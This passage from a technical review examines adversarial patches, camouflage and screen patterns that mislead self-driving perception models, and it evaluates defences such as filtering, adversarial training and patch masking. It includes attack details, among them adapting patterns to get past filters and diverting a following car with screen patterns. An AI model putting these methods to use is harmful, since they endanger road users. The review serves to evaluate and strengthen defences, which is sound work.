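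A simple rule had protected the car. TCP and NEAT ignore the predicted path if it points too far away from the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards that point instead. When the researchers switched the rule off, the car left its lane with TCP but still made the turn with NEAT, probably because of the controller that converts the path into steering. A defence judged only by the predicted path would have been credited with preventing accidents that would not have happened without it.

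The GPS rule still needs an adaptive test, because the researchers built their patches against the network alone. An attacker who knew the rule could aim for a deviation just too small to trigger it. The rule also doesn't protect against a patch that makes the car stop.

Other parts of the software can make an attack worse. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper from 2021, Liang, Jiao and colleagues used simulation to study a road-surface patch that misled OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. OpenPilot combines the lane lines it detects with a path its network predicts, and gives the lane lines less weight when its confidence in them is low. The patch lowered that confidence, so OpenPilot relied more on the predicted path, which the patch had bent towards the opposite lane. The car drifted more than a metre sideways. A defence that corrected the position of the lane lines but left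 the confidence low would probably not have prevented the drift.

The effect of a missed detection also depends on the object and the speed. When Wang and colleagues tested a simulated pedestrian instead of stop signs, even the original attack, an older design of patterned T-shirt, caused collisions. A car using the YOLO v5 detector hit the pedestrian in 60% of runs at 35 mph, 10% at 30 mph and none at 25 mph.

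Timing explains much of the gap between images and outcomes. A defence that restored the sign only within the car's stopping distance would greatly improve the detector's average, and the car would still cross the line. The mix of images in a test set can hide this problem. If $h$ is the sign's height in pixels, $H_{real}$ its real height, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $v$ the car's speed and $\eta$ the number of images per second, then at constant speed the number of images for each pixel of height is

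$$\frac{dF}{dh} = \frac{\eta\, H_{real}\, f}{v\, h^2}$$

where $F$ counts the images recorded so far. Doubling the sign's height in the image cuts this number to a quarter, so a car records many images of small, distant signs and few of large, near ones. A test set with equal numbers of each size gives too much weight to the images that arrive after the last chance to brake.

Closed-loop tests also need enough runs. Wang and colleagues ran each combination of attack, detector and speed ten times. A car that commits no violations in ten runs could still have a true violation rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

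### What a driving score rewards

Researchers who test whole driving programs in CARLA often report its driving score. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the score for a route is

$$DS = R \times P, \qquad P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed, $p_j$ the penalty factor for one type of infraction and $n_j$ the number of times the car committed it. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one stop sign scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 38.4.

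The current version, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, replaces the product with

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle and 0.25 for running a stop sign. The same drive now scores 41.0. The table compares the two versions, assuming that the car commits no other infractions.

| Drive | Version 1.0 | Version 2.1 |
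|---|---|---|
| Full route, one stop sign missed | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Full route, three stop signs missed | 51.2 | 57.1 |
| Full route, one pedestrian hit | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 80% of route, one vehicle hit, one stop sign missed | 38.4 | 41.0 |
| Car halts safely after 70% of route and stays there | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Running a stop sign carries the smallest fixed penalty in both versions. A car that runs one and finishes the route scores higher than a car that a cautious defence stops safely 70% of the way. The score is therefore a poor measure of a defence for stop signs, though it may be sensible in a competition about general driving. Researchers should also report how many signs the car missed.

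CARLA changed its scoring formula in March 2025 because competitors had found that they could score higher by ending a drive early than by risking more infractions. The new formula reduces this incentive, but a defence that makes the car stop early can still raise its score. A car that stops after 80% of the route with no infractions scores 80 points, but it would score 58.8 if it went on to finish the route and hit a vehicle on the way.

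Scores from single drives also vary so much that a useless defence could easily seem to help. Sahu and colleagues simulated electromagnetic interference with the cameras of two driving programs on a 1.13 km route. One program, Interfuser, scored 74.24 without interference and a perfect 100 in three of the nine interference settings. The other, Transfuser, scored 12.96 when weak interference affected every fourth image and 100 when strong interference did. Each figure probably comes from one drive, because 12.96 is exactly 100 × 0.6⁴, the score for four collisions with vehicles.

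An attack can do harm without causing a crash. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a lead car and used changing patterns to draw a following car off its route while it still obeyed traffic rules. In simulation, they diverted it to a destination of their choice on 34 of 39 pairs of routes. Because it uses a screen, this is not a printed camouflage attack, although other drivers might take the screen for advertising. CARLA's leaderboard ends a drive when the car strays more than 30 m from its route, so such an attack would reduce route completion, but the leaderboard would record no collisions or traffic offences.

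### Seventy-two alarms an hour

Most cars will never encounter a disguised sign, so nearly all the images a defence checks will show ordinary roads. Suppose it checks 20 images a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them. It is 99.9% accurate on harmless images, but it checks 72,000 images in an hour of driving, so it raises 72 false alarms an hour. If each one triggered hard braking, the car would be unusable and a danger to the traffic behind it.

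Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. But successive images are almost the same, so a red advertisement that confuses the software in one will probably confuse it in the next. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the rate to about one false reaction in 14,000 hours only if errors in successive images were independent. The 72 alarms might instead come from three advertisements with 24 images each, and the car would still react to all three. Researchers therefore need to count separate false reactions per hour or per kilometre over long stretches of varied road.

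Small test sets can't show that a defence's false-alarm rate is low enough. The detector built by Sahu and colleagues raised no false alarms on 1,780 harmless samples, all from one simulated route. A detector that raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless samples would still have a 17% chance of raising none in a test of that size. Showing with 95% confidence that false braking happens less than once in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours of driving without a single case, or 150,000 km at an average of 50 km/h.

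Because attacks are rare, most alarms will be false, even from a good defence. If one sign in 100,000 is disguised, a defence that catches 90% of disguised signs and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones would raise about 100 false alarms per 100,000 signs and usually catch the one disguised sign. An alarm can still be useful if the car responds mildly, such as by easing off the accelerator and looking again, but full braking needs a far lower false alarm rate. Testers should report what the car does after an alarm, because that determines how many false alarms people could tolerate.

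### Delay, and driving with no attacker about

A defence also takes time to run, during which the car keeps moving. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, give time limits for small research cars that follow a road by camera. The car's neural network must process each image within 33 milliseconds to keep up with 30 images a second, and the car must move its motors within 100 milliseconds of taking the image. They warn that defences that need a lot of computation are difficult to fit on a small onboard computer and can disrupt the timing.

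Those cars move at 1 to 2 m/s, so they travel 10 to 20 cm during a delay of 100 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 m in that time, which is tolerable on many approaches to a stop sign.

A slow defence delays the car's response further if it also reduces the number of images the car can process per second. Baidu's Apollo driving software, whose settings Wang and colleagues used in one of their tests, needs four detections in a row before its tracker registers an object. At 20 images a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 2 m between the first detection and the fourth. If the defence takes 200 milliseconds per image and the software can't start on the next one until it finishes, the car covers more than 8 m. Testers should therefore measure a defence's speed on the computer in the car, with its other software running, rather than on a powerful desktop machine.

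Researchers also need to show how the defended car drives when nobody is attacking it. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's safety controller, which restricts how the car drives, with limiting the damage from their attacks. But the controller also made the car drive slowly and stop unnecessarily, so it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Version 2.1 of the leaderboard penalises a car for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic, so it reveals this problem more clearly than the older version that Sahu and colleagues used.

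### From the simulator to a printed sign

Simulation is cheap and safe, and it lets researchers repeat a drive with one change at a time, but its images can be unrealistic. Wong and colleagues found that CARLA's daylight washed out the colours of their patches, and a patch made without correcting for lighting did not stop the car. They eventually switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, so each patch kept nearly its intended colours in any light, whereas a printed patch on a real road will look paler in bright sun and darker in shade.

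This gap can distort the test of a defence in two ways. If the simulator weakens the attack so much that it fails, the defence will seem to have protected a car that was already safe. If the simulated patch keeps perfect colours and sharp edges, a defence that looks for unusual patterns may find it more easily than it would find a worn print on a dirty sign.

Wang and colleagues used detection rates from filmed signs in a simulated drive. This compromise includes the effects of printing, sunlight and a real camera, though they used a phone camera and filmed only in sunny weather.

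The simulation also has a less obvious flaw, because it removed detections at random, image by image. With Apollo's settings, the tracker drops a sign after six misses in a row. If each image has an independent 60% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the sign in any given six images is under 5%. On a real approach, neighbouring images are similar, so misses tend to cluster and long gaps are more likely. The older attacks may therefore be somewhat more dangerous than the simulated drives suggested.

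The next step is to include more of the real car in the test. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform, built on CARLA, that runs closed-loop tests with the driving software alone, with the car's computer hardware, and with an actual vehicle. Each level adds real delays or real motion. But if the images still come from the simulator, even the test with a vehicle omits the effects of printing the disguise and viewing it through a real camera lens.

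Small physical cars use real cameras and can drive past real prints, but they move slowly. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 cm to stop from 2 m/s and about 19 m from 50 km/h, so a defence that responds in time in the laboratory may respond too late on a road. The most convincing test would use a printed pattern and the car's own camera and computer, at ordinary road speeds on a closed track, in more than one kind of light.

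Few researchers run physical tests, even when they are testing attacks. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the cameras and other sensors of self-driving vehicles. Most of the studies relied on recorded data or simulation, and only some included physical tests. The reviewers acknowledge that cost, safety rules and access to equipment are obstacles, and suggest using test tracks and testing with car hardware.

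### What regulators and standards ask

The main security rule for vehicles is UN Regulation 155, which the European Union has applied to all new cars since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to run a process for managing security, assess the risks to each type of vehicle and test its protections before approval. An annex lists threats they must consider, most of which concern networks, software updates and access to the car's electronics. The entry closest to a disguised object covers tampering with the information a sensor collects, and the annex gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Manufacturers must also consider other relevant risks, which could include a patterned sign, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for such signs.

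ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, explains how engineers can do such a risk assessment. One of its methods rates an attack's feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and access it needs. A printed patch needs cheap equipment and no access to the car, but possibly a lot of expertise, so research on transfer between models is directly relevant to the rating. The standard leaves the choice of tests to the manufacturer.

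ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the risk that a model's wrong output leads to dangerous behaviour. It sets no pass mark for disguised objects either.

Rules on automated driving take a similar approach. For security, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires compliance with Regulation 155. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relies largely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the manufacturer prepares and assessors examine.

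In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of seeking approval before sale. NIST, the US standards institute, has finalised guidelines on attacks against AI systems, but they are voluntary and not specific to vehicles.

An assessor working under Regulation 155 could ask a manufacturer how its cars handle disguised signs. But the manufacturer can get approval without driving a car past such a sign if the risk assessment gives an acceptable reason for treating the danger as low.

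## Filtering the image and retraining the model

Filtering and retraining both work without finding the attacking pattern. A filter treats the whole image the same way, and retraining changes the model so that patterns disturb it less. Neither needs an extra sensor, which makes both attractive for road signs. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well six such defences worked when judging the distance to the vehicle in front and when detecting stop signs.

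### Four ways to clean a picture

Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. With a three-by-three window, the software sorts nine brightness values and keeps the fifth. A lone white pixel on a red sign disappears, while the edge between the sign and the sky stays fairly sharp. The method is meant for attacks made of isolated pixels or thin lines. It fails against a black sticker 20 pixels wide, because nearly every window inside the sticker contains nine black pixels, whose median is also black.

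Reducing the colour depth rounds each pixel to one of a few levels, which assumes that the attack makes only small changes. Camera images usually have 256 levels per colour, and rounding to eight levels groups these into bands 32 steps wide. Noise that shifts a pixel by 8 steps usually leaves it in the same band, so rounding removes the change. But about one pixel in four is close enough to the edge of a band to cross it, and rounding then enlarges the shift to a full band. Rounding leaves bold black and white stickers almost unchanged.

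Random resizing scales the picture by an unpredictable amount and fills the border with blank pixels. It relies on the assumption that a pattern fools the network only at particular positions and sizes.

Diffusion repair is more ambitious. A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures, and many image generators use one. In the standard method, software adds random noise to the camera's image to drown the pattern, and the model then reconstructs a clean picture step by step. *TARO* (2026) describes a built-in tension between robustness and fidelity: more noise hides more of the attack but also more of the scene. Chen and colleagues used a variant called DiffPIR, which alternates between two steps. The model first estimates a clean picture $x_0$, and the software then pulls that estimate back towards the camera's image $y$. If the only damage is added noise,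 the second step is

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \left( \|y - x\|^2 + \rho\,\|x - x_0\|^2 \right) = \frac{y + \rho\, x_0}{1 + \rho}$$

where $\rho$ sets the weight of the model's estimate and changes from step to step. At $\rho = 1$, half of every pixel's value comes from the attacked image. A small $\rho$ preserves the real sign and the pattern with it, while a large one lets the model paint in what it expects to find. The premise is that the attacked picture looks less natural than the true one, so that making it more natural also makes it more accurate.

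All four filters work only if the pattern differs measurably from ordinary scenery. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) points this out and presents an attack that exploits it against models that draw road maps from camera images. The attack takes its patterns from a diffusion model trained on real driving scenes, so a filter has no unnatural signal to remove.

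Filtering can also fail against patterns designed to survive changes in the image. A pattern that works through fog or blur will probably also work through a median filter. In *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) built a full-body car camouflage using simulated images with many combinations of sunlight and fog, and randomly varied the scale, brightness and contrast. In weather they had not used to build it, the average precision (AP) of six detectors fell from 72.9 on a plain car to 8.4 on the camouflaged one. Sun and colleagues included random blur and changes of scale when they designed their screen patterns. In a physical test, patterns on a phone screen turned the steering by an average of 20.5 degrees one way and 13.1 degrees the other.

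### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training leaves the image alone and changes the model. Its usual definition is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training image from the collection $D$, $y$ is the right answer for that image, $f_\theta$ is the model with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $L$ measures the model's error. The inner part searches for the alteration $\delta$, within the budget $\epsilon$, that maximizes the error. The outer part adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average worst-case error across the training images. In practice, the software repeatedly attacks the current model and corrects it a little, which may take several days.

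Adversarial training assumes that future attacks will stay within the limit on image changes used in training, and that the search for attacks during training comes close to finding the worst case within that limit. To defend against patches, engineers can train the model on large changes confined to a small area instead of faint noise.

Chen and colleagues used a simpler procedure. They generated attacked images in advance (416 of stop signs and 9,600 frames of driving video) and retrained the models on them. This left out the inner search, so the attacks did not change as the models improved. A model can do well on such a fixed set by learning to recognise its particular patterns.

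Contrastive learning also retrains the model, but it works on the internal description that the network computes for each picture. The software makes two altered copies of every picture, for example by cropping or recolouring, and trains the network to give both copies similar descriptions. For a batch of $N$ pictures, the error to minimise is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i')/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\big)}$$

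where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the descriptions of the two copies, sim measures their similarity, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest mismatches count. The fraction grows when copies of one picture match each other better than they match other pictures. This should help against an attack if the attack shifts the description in much the same way as ordinary alterations do. An attacker looks for shifts that ordinary alterations do not produce, so there is little reason to expect it.

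### A car that seems 34 metres further away

For the distance task, Chen and colleagues used Supercombo, OpenPilot's network. They altered the part of each recorded video frame that showed the vehicle ahead and measured how much this changed the network's distance estimate. The strongest attack was Auto-PGD, which follows the gradient over many steps and adjusts the step size. When the vehicle was within 20 m, Auto-PGD made it seem 34.45 m further away on average. A car 15 m ahead would appear to be nearly 50 m ahead, so the software would not brake.

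The table gives average errors in metres. Positive numbers mean the vehicle seemed too far away, and negative numbers mean it seemed too close. Random noise was the mildest disturbance, and the results for it show roughly what each defence does when nobody is attacking.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m | Random noise, 0–20 m | Random noise, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
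| Median blurring | 25.57 | 2.20 | -0.02 | -1.89 |
| Reduced colour depth | 28.87 | 0.94 | 1.66 | -2.57 |
| Random resizing | 5.04 | -21.25 | 4.51 | -24.18 |
| Diffusion repair | 4.98 | -3.77 | -1.06 | -5.27 |
| Training on mixed attacks | 5.84 | 1.47 | 0.25 | -43.04 |
| Training on random noise | 7.43 | 7.01 | not tested | not tested |

Random resizing produced almost the same errors whatever the attack, despite its excellent result in the first column. Within 20 m, the errors were between 4.5 and 5.0 m under all three attacks and under random noise. The filter removed nearly all of the attack's effect but introduced an error of its own. If vehicles were on average in the middle of each range, the filtered system would place a car 10 m away at 15 m and one 70 m away at 49 m, shrinking the distance between them from 60 m to 34 m. Chen and colleagues suggest that random changes erase the few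 pixels a distant vehicle occupies. That may explain why distant vehicles seem closer, but not why near ones seem further away.

Diffusion repair had a smaller bias of this kind, making distant vehicles seem about 3 to 5 m too close under every disturbance. At close range, it did not fully remove the effect of CAP-Attack, which tunes a pattern on the vehicle ahead from frame to frame. The error was 8.42 m under this attack, compared with -1.06 m under random noise.

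Mixed training, on examples from all four kinds of disturbance, seems the best compromise apart from the error of -43.04 m. With an error that large, a car 70 m ahead would seem to be 27 m ahead. At 85 km/h, the gap would appear to be 1.1 seconds instead of 3.0, and the self-driving car might brake hard for no reason. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to training that favours close range at the expense of long range. But the same model's errors at 60 to 80 m were only 0.16 to 1.47 m under the three real attacks, so its worst result came under the mildest disturbance. A misprint or a fault in one run could also explain it.

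The last row of the table casts doubt on how much the model learned from the attacks. Retraining on random noise alone cut the close-range Auto-PGD error to 7.43 m, almost as low as mixed training did, although the training images contained no Auto-PGD examples. The attack patterns probably exploited the exact weights of the original network, which any retraining changes. Beyond 20 m, mixed training helped more, leaving errors of 1.5 to 3.4 m, compared with 4.9 to 7.0 m for noise alone.

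These figures are all signed averages, so an estimate 20 m too long and one 20 m too short would cancel out. A defence could score near zero even if its estimates were wrong in every frame. The typical size of the errors, regardless of sign, would have been more useful for setting a following distance.

The attacks also differed from a vinyl pattern on a van because the software could recalculate the pattern for every frame. A printed pattern has to work unchanged throughout the approach, so the undefended network's 34 m error probably overstates the error a printed pattern could cause.

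### Stop signs that stayed visible

The stop-sign test evaluated YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, trained to find only stop signs. The table shows its AP under each disturbance. FGSM is a one-step gradient attack, and RP2 is the sticker method by Eykholt and colleagues, here with the stickers added to the pictures digitally.

| Defence | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
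| None | 70.5 | 72.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 |
| Median blurring | 94.6 | 85.5 | 98.8 | 89.5 |
| Reduced colour depth | 70.2 | 74.0 | 93.8 | 89.0 |
| Random resizing | 83.0 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 87.4 |
| Diffusion repair | 99.5 | 97.8 | 99.5 | 93.7 |
| Training on mixed attacks | 90.6 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 82.0 |
| Training on RP2 only | 55.1 | 40.8 | 88.1 | not tested |

Auto-PGD, by far the strongest attack on distance, barely affected this detector, while random noise did the most damage. This suggests that Auto-PGD was badly tuned for the task or had a much smaller budget than the noise, but the paper gives neither the budgets nor the strength of the noise. Detectors from the contrastive learning test scored about 99.5 on clean pictures, so no defence could have gained more than four or five points against Auto-PGD or much more than ten against RP2.

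RP2 matters most here because it is the only one of these attacks designed for real signs. Median blurring and reduced colour depth had almost no effect on it, as expected with bold stickers. All four retrained detectors tested on RP2 scored lower than the undefended one. They found slightly more of the signs but also produced more false detections. Diffusion repair did best, raising the score by just under five points.

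Retraining a detector on a fixed set of attacked images can make it weaker against other attacks. After training on RP2 alone, the detector scored 40.8 under FGSM, compared with 72.7 for the detector with no defence. RP2 makes bold changes inside the sign, whereas FGSM in its usual form makes small changes across the whole image. Training on stickers doesn't help against faint noise, and with only 416 pictures the detector may lose part of what it had learned before. Chen and colleagues call this overfitting. It did not happen in the distance task, where training on CAP-Attack cut the close-range error under Auto-PGD to 7.78 m.

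The researchers tried contrastive learning only on stop signs, where it raised the AP under RP2 by one to four points. Under FGSM, the retrained detectors found 52% to 59% of the signs, fewer than the 61% found by the undefended detector, although the researchers describe this performance as strong.

This test treats each picture separately, so even the worst scores in the table do not show that a car would have failed to stop.

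### Old patterns and slow repairs

Chen and colleagues computed their patterns in advance and used the same ones against every filter and retrained model, so none of these attacks was adapted to the defence. An attacker who expected median blurring could include the blur in the search for a pattern. To defeat random resizing, the attacker could average over many sizes, as designers of printed patterns do anyway. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated that defence this way in 2018. Against a retrained model, the attacker would run the search again.

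Diffusion repair is harder to attack because the gradient must pass through many noisy steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack designed to handle this, and *ADBM* (2024) later found that adaptive tests of the standard method had still been too weak. The scores near 99 in the table therefore apply to an attacker who did not know about the repair.

Processing time is a more immediate obstacle. DiffPIR took 1 to 2 seconds per image, during which a car at 85 km/h travels 24 to 47 m. That car needs about 28 m to stop under full braking, so it could travel farther while DiffPIR repairs an image than while braking. The simple filters took about 20 milliseconds, in which the car travels half a metre, and a retrained model adds no processing time.

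Reported repair times vary widely with the method and the computer. *DRIFT* (2025) measured 5.5 to 17 seconds per image for DiffPure, the standard method, which took longer when it added more noise. *DBLP* (2025) reports a faster version that takes 0.2 seconds and says this makes real-time repair feasible. At 85 km/h, a car still travels 4.7 m in that time, and if it records 20 images a second, it would record four more while repairing one.

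### Attacking the model throughout its training

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, ran the full min-max procedure on object detectors and then tested the trained models against new attacks. Their method places a patch at a random position on an object, divides it into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 steps. The method updates the patch and the noise along with the model, and reuses gradients so that training takes about as much computation as usual.

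Training used everyday objects, while the tests used people and three attacks, one with a patch and two with patterned clothing. The table gives the average precision (AP) of each trained version of the Faster R-CNN detector under white-box attacks.

| Training | Patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
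| Faint noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches and noise combined | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches did not help even against new patches. Training on faint noise worked better against all three attacks, although no printed pattern resembles such noise. This is probably because noise covers the whole image and forces the network to rely less on fragile details everywhere, while a patch trains it only where the patch is. Doubling the size of the training patches made the defense weaker against AdvTexture, cutting the AP from 50.8 to 24.6, perhaps because the larger patches hid so much of the object that little remained to learn from.

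The combined method lowered AP on ordinary pictures of people by less than one point. It did not work equally well on every detector. DN-DETR, a more recent design, reached an AP of 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture. In four videos of people wearing printed versions of the clothing, the trained Faster R-CNN detected the wearers in most frames, while the standard one often missed them.

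This is better evidence for adversarial training than the tests by Chen and colleagues, because the attacker could respond to the defence. But Li and colleagues tested people in patterned clothes, and did not test road signs or use a moving car. A score of 60 also means many missed detections, and a car's tracker might or might not fill those gaps.

### Drivers trained end to end

For an end-to-end driving model, planning a safe path matters more than labelling objects correctly. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the min-max procedure to two end-to-end research models, UniAD and VAD, which plan a path from the images of six cameras. Both are built from distinct modules. UniAD, for example, has modules that track objects, map the road, predict motion, predict which space other objects will occupy, and plan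 the path.

If engineers harden only the tracking, the planner may still react badly to the small errors that get through. So Zhang and colleagues add noise to the camera images and also to the signals that pass between modules. They choose all of this noise to raise the combined error

$$L_{total} = \sum_j W_j L_j$$

where $L_j$ is the error of module $j$ and $W_j$ its weight. Every 100 batches of training images, the software gives more weight to modules whose errors are falling slowly. The reported weights stayed within about 2% of where they started, so this adjustment was slight. Training UniAD this way took about a day for each pass through the data.

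The tests measured error as the average distance, over the next three seconds, between the planned path and the one the human driver took. Under the strongest standard attack, training reduced UniAD's error from 2.55 to 1.78 m, but its error with no attack rose from 1.08 to 1.28 m. VAD gained much less. Its error fell from 1.35 to 1.24 m under the same attack and rose from 0.73 to 1.08 m with no attack. Training would lower VAD's overall average error only if attackers altered more than three-quarters of the images it received. For UniAD, the threshold is about a fifth. Averages understate the value of preventing one large error that causes a crash, but the increase in error with no attack affects every ordinary journey.

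VAD's results are also hard to reconcile. After training, its error was lower under one gradient attack (0.89 m) than with no attack (1.08 m). Either that attack was not working or the two figures come from different conditions.

Zhang and colleagues did attack the trained models directly, using three attacks designed around the training method that add noise in every module. Against the most damaging of these, training cut UniAD's error by 58%, or 3.49 m, to about 2.5 m, which is still most of the way into the next lane. These attacks are stronger than a disguised object in one way, because an attacker with a printer can't add noise between modules. They are possibly weaker in another, because each ran for only five steps, while Li and colleagues used 200 for one of theirs. Zhang and colleagues used no printed patterns.

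Zhang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, adding one fixed noise pattern to every camera image. VAD's driving score dropped from 37.72 to 25.64. For the trained version under attack, the results table gives 35.39, a nearly full recovery, but the text gives 26.87, almost no recovery. UniAD lost only 1.5 points to the attack, so there was little to recover. The paper gives no CARLA scores for the trained models without an attack, so it is unknown whether the training worsened ordinary driving in these tests.

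These drivers can be robust to patches without being robust to noise. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked several planners that generate possible paths and score them. In a patch test on one recorded drive, a planner hardened by varied training images lost 10.2% of its score, the smallest loss in that comparison, but it remained highly vulnerable to digital noise. Li and colleagues' results give some hope that a driver trained on noise can resist patches, which is the case that matters for UniAD and VAD.

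### One camouflage, seen by six cameras

Many recent driving systems merge the images from all their cameras into a single map of the surroundings, seen from above. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a car camouflage designed to fool such models. The method disturbs the part of the merged map where the car should be, rather than lowering a detector's confidence. In simulation, the camouflage cut the average precision of BEVFormer-base, the model used to design it, from 61.8 to 19.1. Three other models missed a full-size Audi covered in the printed pattern in about half the cases where they had detected it in plain paint.

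The paper's appendix reports tests of filters and retraining against the simulated camouflage. Light blurring of the camera images lowered the AP further, to between 16.5 and 17.1, and heavier blurring raised it only to 28.3. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, lowered the AP at every setting, to 11.3 at the strongest. The same compression did not harm detection of the plain car. So the model was detecting the camouflaged car partly from details that the filter removed, while the camouflage pattern survived.

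Retraining seemed to work far better. Lyu and colleagues made 500 pictures of the camouflaged car from camera positions not used in the test, and trained each model further on them. BEVFormer-base recovered to 61.5, almost its score on the plain car. The smaller versions recovered less. BEVFormer-small rose from 28.5 to 47.9, against 72.1 on the plain car, and BEVFormer-tiny rose only from 38.1 to 41.6, against 51.4. A smaller network may lack the capacity to learn the new appearance without getting worse at something else, which would be a problem for cars with less powerful computers.

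The retrained models were trained and tested on the same camouflage and the same model of car, so they may have learned only to associate this particular pattern with a car. One of the other models, which marks the area that vehicles occupy, had a higher overlap score on the camouflaged car after retraining (0.614) than on the plain car before retraining (0.509). Extra training on simulated pictures of this Audi must therefore account for some of the gain. Retraining a second copy on 500 pictures of the car in plain paint would have shown how much.

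Lyu and colleagues did not report how the retrained models perform on plain cars or other patterns, and they did not design a new camouflage to fool them. The original camouflage took about 20 hours to compute on a single graphics processor.

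## Finding and masking the disguised area

A defence can find the attacking pattern and paint over it, usually in black, so that the detector receives an otherwise ordinary scene. Filters and retraining, by contrast, leave the pattern in the picture and are meant to reduce its effect. A mask that covers the whole pattern removes every pixel the attacker can use, but if it also covers most of a stop sign, the car can no longer read the sign.

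### What gives a patch away

The software needs some property that separates a patch from scenery, and the most direct way to get one is to train a network on examples. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a segmenter, a network that labels every pixel as patch or not patch. During training they also attacked the segmenter, so that it learned from patterns designed to escape it. Their defence, SAC, then fills gaps in the segmenter's mask. It slides a square of each plausible size over the image and keeps every position where the square $S$ and the mask $\hat{M}$ nearly agree:

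$$\frac{d_H(\hat{M}, S)}{s^2} \le \gamma$$

Here $d_H$ counts the pixels on which the two differ, $s$ is the side of the square, and $\gamma$ is the tolerance. SAC blanks out every square it keeps. If the real patch is a square of a listed size and the segmenter's mistakes total at most $\gamma$ of its area, the patch is one of those squares, so the final mask covers all of it.

NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO use object detectors trained to draw boxes around patches. Other defences rely on statistical signs of a patch. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, Jedi flags areas with high entropy (pixel values that are hard to predict), and Zmask flags unusually strong activity inside the detector's own network. DIFFender and NutNet use generative models, which reproduce familiar scenery well but unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large difference between the image and its reconstruction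 suggests a patch. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, as whole-image repair does, but here the model helps to locate the patch.

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) presents ADAV, which is designed for cars. ADAV looks for a patch only when an image is inconsistent with the ones before it. It traces which pixels contributed most to the inconsistency and covers them with neutral blocks of 20 by 20 pixels. Small blocks can follow an irregular outline, and they hide less of the scene in a false alarm.

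### One image, step by step

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) base *PAD* on two properties that they expect every patch to have. A patch's content can't be predicted from its surroundings, and its image quality differs from theirs because it has a different origin. PAD needs no training on patches to look for one on a pedestrian's coat, for example.

PAD first slides a small window over the image and computes the mutual information between each window and its neighbours above, below, left and right:

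$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are pixel values in the two windows. The result measures how much one window reveals about the other.

Next, PAD compresses the image as a JPEG at several quality settings and records how much each pixel changes. JPEG describes small blocks of the image by numbers and rounds each number to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step of 10, a value of 37 becomes 40, and compressing the image again with the same step leaves it at 40. An area already compressed at that setting therefore barely changes, while an area with a different compression history changes more.

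PAD scales the two resulting maps to the same range, averages them and discards the lowest 80% of values. It then removes isolated specks and closes small gaps. Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, outlines every distinct area in the picture. PAD paints an area black if more than half of it lies within the remaining map, then passes the picture to the detector.

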